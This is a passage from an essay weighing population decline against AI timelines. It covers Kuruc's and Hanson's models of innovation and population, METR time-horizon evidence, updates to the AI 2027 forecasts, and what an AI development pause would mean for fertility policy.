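The model keeps Chad Jones's link between population and ideas, but Kuruc points out that a larger population also means more people living through each year before a discovery. If the population had always been half as large, someone as talented as Mozart would probably have been born later. But only half as many people would have lived through each year without his music, so the same number would have missed out.

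In his basic model, the level of technology is

A(i) = (βθi + A₀^β)^(1/β)

where i is the total number of years that people have lived so far, A₀ is the starting level of technology, θ is how productive research is, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Neither the date nor the size of the population appears in the formula. A larger population goes through the same history faster.

If a technology that ends humanity arrives after 200 billion people have been born, about 80 billion births remain, since about 120 billion people have been born already. Those births would take about 570 years at 140 million a year, or about 1,140 years at 70 million a year. The same number of people would live in either case, with the same technology.

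The result changes if research output is not proportional to the number of researchers. Kuruc assumes that output grows with the number of researchers raised to the power λ, which is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they make each other more productive. In the dangerous-technology case, doubling a constant population multiplies the number of future lives by 2^(1−λ).

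| What ends humanity | Future lives if the population doubles |
|---|---|
| An asteroid on a fixed date | Twice as many |
| A dangerous technology, with λ = 0.75 | 19% more |
| A dangerous technology, with λ = 1 | No change |
| A dangerous technology, with λ = 1.25 | 16% fewer |

Kuruc suspects that the best single guess is that a larger population only speeds up history. But he considers two cases where it would also help, one where technology makes people safer and one where low fertility itself causes extinction. He concludes that more people probably means more lives overall. On the forum, he placed himself at 60 percent agreement that depopulation is bad. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (2026), he warns against complacency about depopulation.

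The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer a more hopeful model of dangerous technology in *Existential risk and growth*. They argue that the risk of extinction may rise as technology advances, then fall as societies become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In their model, faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first but improves its chance of surviving in the long run. If they are right, and a larger population speeds up growth, extra people would help humanity get through the dangerous period sooner.

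In all of these models, children born now have little influence over AI that arrives within 20 years. They could speed up AI only in the delayed-AI case, which is also the only case in the table where fertility work has any value. Some of that value disappears if delayed AI would be just as dangerous.

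## The reply that AI timelines are overconfident

The case for putting fertility second weakens as p rises, and some critics think AI-risk advocates have set p far too low. The economist Robin Hanson, who has developed this reply in the most detail, expects human-level AI to take more than a century. He argues that a shrinking population could stop the world from building it for many centuries after that.

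### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from the premise that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. Chad Jones ties new ideas to the number of people looking for them, while Hanson ties them to total output, which also falls when there are fewer people. He says firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation in other ways, without much success. He therefore expects that once the population shrinks, the economy will shrink with it and innovation will "grind to a halt".

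He expects the pause to last until well after fertility recovers, which could take many centuries. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, he said that people in the Greek and Roman empires complained about low fertility among their elites but never fixed it. The postwar American baby boom lasted only a decade or two. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually make the population grow again. These groups would lose little by rejecting new technology, because hardly any would be appearing.

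To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson imagines an economy that grows steadily and then abruptly starts shrinking forever. It keeps producing after the switch, but its total output from then on is finite. He asks how many more years of growth would have produced the same total.

Let Y be yearly output at the switch, D the economy's doubling time while it grows, and H its halving time while it shrinks.

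- If growth continued, output after t years would be Y × 2^(t/D). Over T years that adds up to (YD / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).
- If the economy shrinks, output after t years is Y × 2^(−t/H). Over all future time that adds up to YH / ln 2.

Setting the two totals equal gives D × (2^(T/D) − 1) = H, and therefore

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson puts D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980. He assumes that growth lasts another 30 years and that the economy then shrinks as fast as the population.

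| Children per woman | H | T | Total innovation left, including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

Hanson gives 1.68 children per woman for the last row, but with a replacement rate of 2.1, that fertility rate would halve the population in about 93 years and leave 85 years' worth of innovation. Either way, he concludes that the world should expect at most another century's worth of innovation, and perhaps only half that. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by this deadline.

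The deadline is an amount of innovation, measured in years at the old pace, and reaching it can take a very different number of calendar years. Hanson counted 73 years forward from late 2023 to about 2097, but innovation would continue after that, dwindling for centuries. With H at 60 years, his assumptions imply the following waits for a new technology.

| Innovation the technology still needs | Time until it arrives |
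|---|---|
| 10 years' worth | 10 years |
| 30 years' worth | 30 years |
| 50 years' worth | About 63 years |
| 60 years' worth | About 100 years |
| 70 years' worth | About 208 years |
| 74 years' worth or more | Never, unless the population recovers |

Population decline doesn't delay a technology that needs 30 years' worth of innovation or less. Beyond that, a technology slightly harder to build can take far longer to arrive.

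### Why Hanson expects AI in 2150

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of expert forecasts, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He mentioned GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems then in the news, so the forecast is from around 2022. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

His main reason is that impressive demonstrations have misled people before. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about remarkable new AI systems, decided that machines must be close to matching human thought, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years on AI research. He later concluded that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. He argues that people misjudge how far AI is from matching human thought because their own minds feel simple to them. He prefers to track the share of world income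 that goes to AI, which was very low and rising slowly when he wrote.

If Hanson meant 2150 as a forecast for a world that keeps growing, AI was still nearly 130 years' worth of innovation away when he made the forecast. None of his three scenarios provides that much, so AI would not arrive until the population recovered.

Yet Hanson expects AI to transform the economy if it arrives. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but factories can't make the people who run them. If they could make AI workers, he argues, the economy could double every few months. He also accepts that machines could replace the people missing because of low fertility and keep innovation going. His disagreement with AI-risk advocates on this point is mostly about when AI will arrive.

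### Testing the innovation model

Several readers objected in the comments under Hanson's post. One thought that innovation had caused population growth more than the other way round, and that with much better institutions a world with a tenth of today's people could still innovate faster. Hanson would presumably answer that people have long tried to improve those institutions. Another reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death. But Europe's population recovered from the plague, whereas Hanson describes a decline that continues for generations.

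A third reader wanted to count innovation per year of human life instead of per calendar year. This is close to Kuruc's argument that a larger population only speeds up history. It is a good reason to worry less about a pause, but it doesn't help predict whether AI will arrive before the pause does.

Some of Hanson's numbers also look too pessimistic. If he used the UN's population peak of 2084, his 73 years' worth of innovation would become about 104. The economy could also keep growing after the population peaks. A population that halves every 60 years falls by about 1.2 percent a year, so total output would still rise if output per person grew by 1.5 percent a year. Hanson allows that the economy might peak later than the population, but doubts that such corrections would change his answer much.

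His model is weaker when applied to AI because it describes innovation in general. Companies can spend a larger share of the world's output on AI even while total output falls. If the economy halved and AI research's share of it doubled, spending on AI research would stay the same.

Even if the model is right, it implies a threat to AI only if AI is still more than about thirty years away. Hanson's argument therefore depends much more on his forecast of AI than on his theory of innovation, and most of the evidence about how fast AI is progressing is newer than that forecast.

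### What the evidence on AI progress shows

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in late 2028.

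This is better evidence than the demonstrations that misled Hanson in 1983, because METR compares models with people who attempted the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the trend's doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

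*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but the growth since March 2025 has been on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

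AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

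Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view of economists who expect bottlenecks to stop such gains early, though a shortage could still appear later.

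Forecasters' recent record also counts against Hanson. Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. He suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, a good guess was that it would take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast of two to three years in the same way gives AGI by about 2035 at the latest. Eighteen months is a short record compared with seventy years of premature hopes for AI, but recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress, the opposite of the error Hanson warns about.

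### Why the dates could still slip

Models do best on work that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Running a school or choosing a research direction is more like designing evaluations or scoring philosophical arguments than writing software.

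AI agents also perform worse inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

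The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that well-known forecasts are badly wrong. He extrapolated from benchmarks that the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, about 12 minutes, and he says the gap is growing. Critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI.

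If Naam is right about the 12 minutes, and real-world horizons double only once a year, they would still reach a working year in about 13 years, around 2040. That is a long delay for someone planning for superintelligence in 2027, but it is before any projected peak in world population. The larger uncertainty is about work that can't be measured on this scale, such as nursing or construction, and about how quickly institutions would adopt AI that could do it.

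The best-known short forecast has also moved back and forth. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. They later said that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group had put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

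In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would.

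After METR's report on Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as they now think METR found.

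Forecasters who change their minds this much should not be very confident about any particular year. But even 2034, the latest of these dates for superintelligence, is more than twenty years before the earliest projected population peak. The evidence makes Hanson's median of 2150 hard to defend, but it leaves more doubt about whether AI will have transformed hospitals and pension systems by the 2040s, when some of the harm from ageing will be well advanced.

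### What the Collinses expect from AI

Not every pronatalist shares Hanson's doubts about AI. Malcolm and Simone Collins call AI a "huge modifier" of what population decline will be like. Their podcast episode *What Does A Birth Rate Collapse Future Look Like?* describes how that decline might look in 150 years. If AI doesn't become capable enough in time, people will explore decaying cities that are too dangerous to walk through. If it does, machines might maintain the roads and buildings of nearly empty cities, and drones might police them. Perhaps one Orthodox Jewish quarter would be busy.

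Even the second future, in which AI replaces the missing workers but not the missing people, is bad for those who want humanity to flourish. This helps explain why the Collinses still care about birth rates. They also think AI will make some things worse for people sooner.

They expect technology to change reproduction too. Malcolm Collins thinks artificial wombs for humans are at least about six years away, and both expect China to be the first country to use them to produce citizens. That is speculation, and he dismisses a reported Chinese "pregnancy robot" as almost certainly fake. But if he is right about artificial wombs, raising birth rates now is less urgent.

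### How each problem could change the other

*Dueling Lines*, a 2024 post on the forum The Motte, argues that forecasts of AI and population should take account of each other, which most don't. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which only a rich, educated and globalized economy can supply. The writer argues that if ageing and a shrinking workforce broke up world trade before AGI arrived, no country could make enough chips to reach it. If AGI came first, it would replace the missing workers and keep the global economy together. The writer has no idea which will happen first.

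The dependence is real, but the choice is less stark. Existing chips would keep working for years if production stopped, and researchers could look for ways to do more with them. Demographic change is also slow, and nearly everyone who will work in a chip factory in the 2030s has already been born. A war could cut off the supply of chips much sooner, but a higher birth rate would not prevent that.

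Population decline is therefore unlikely to delay AI that is already close. But if AI is much harder than expected, population decline and the delay reinforce each other, as in Hanson's model, where AI that needs 60 years' worth of innovation takes 100 years to arrive. This makes the delayed-AI case worse than if the two were independent, which is a reason to give it more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

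A pause could create the same case even if AI is close. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Hanson warns that slowing AI on purpose would make his deadline harder to meet. That would be a serious problem if AI still needed 60 years' worth of innovation, but not if it needed only a few years' worth. In his middle scenario, the world economy grows to about 2.4 times its present size before it starts to shrink, and is still about as large as today after a century. Developers could pause for that century and then finish the work at roughly today's pace, as long as the necessary knowledge survived.

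A pause in AI development of five or ten years would barely change how much birth rates matter, because children born now would still be at school when it ended. During a fifty-year pause, those children would become the workers, taxpayers and researchers of a world without advanced AI, and they might also be the people trying to make AI safe. Developers could keep using existing models, which would offset some of the shortage of workers, but the argument from short timelines would no longer justify neglecting birth rates.

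AI-risk advocates who want a pause that long and think they will probably get it should therefore put p much higher than their forecasts of unrestricted AI progress imply. Advocates who want the pause but expect governments and companies to refuse it can consistently keep p low.
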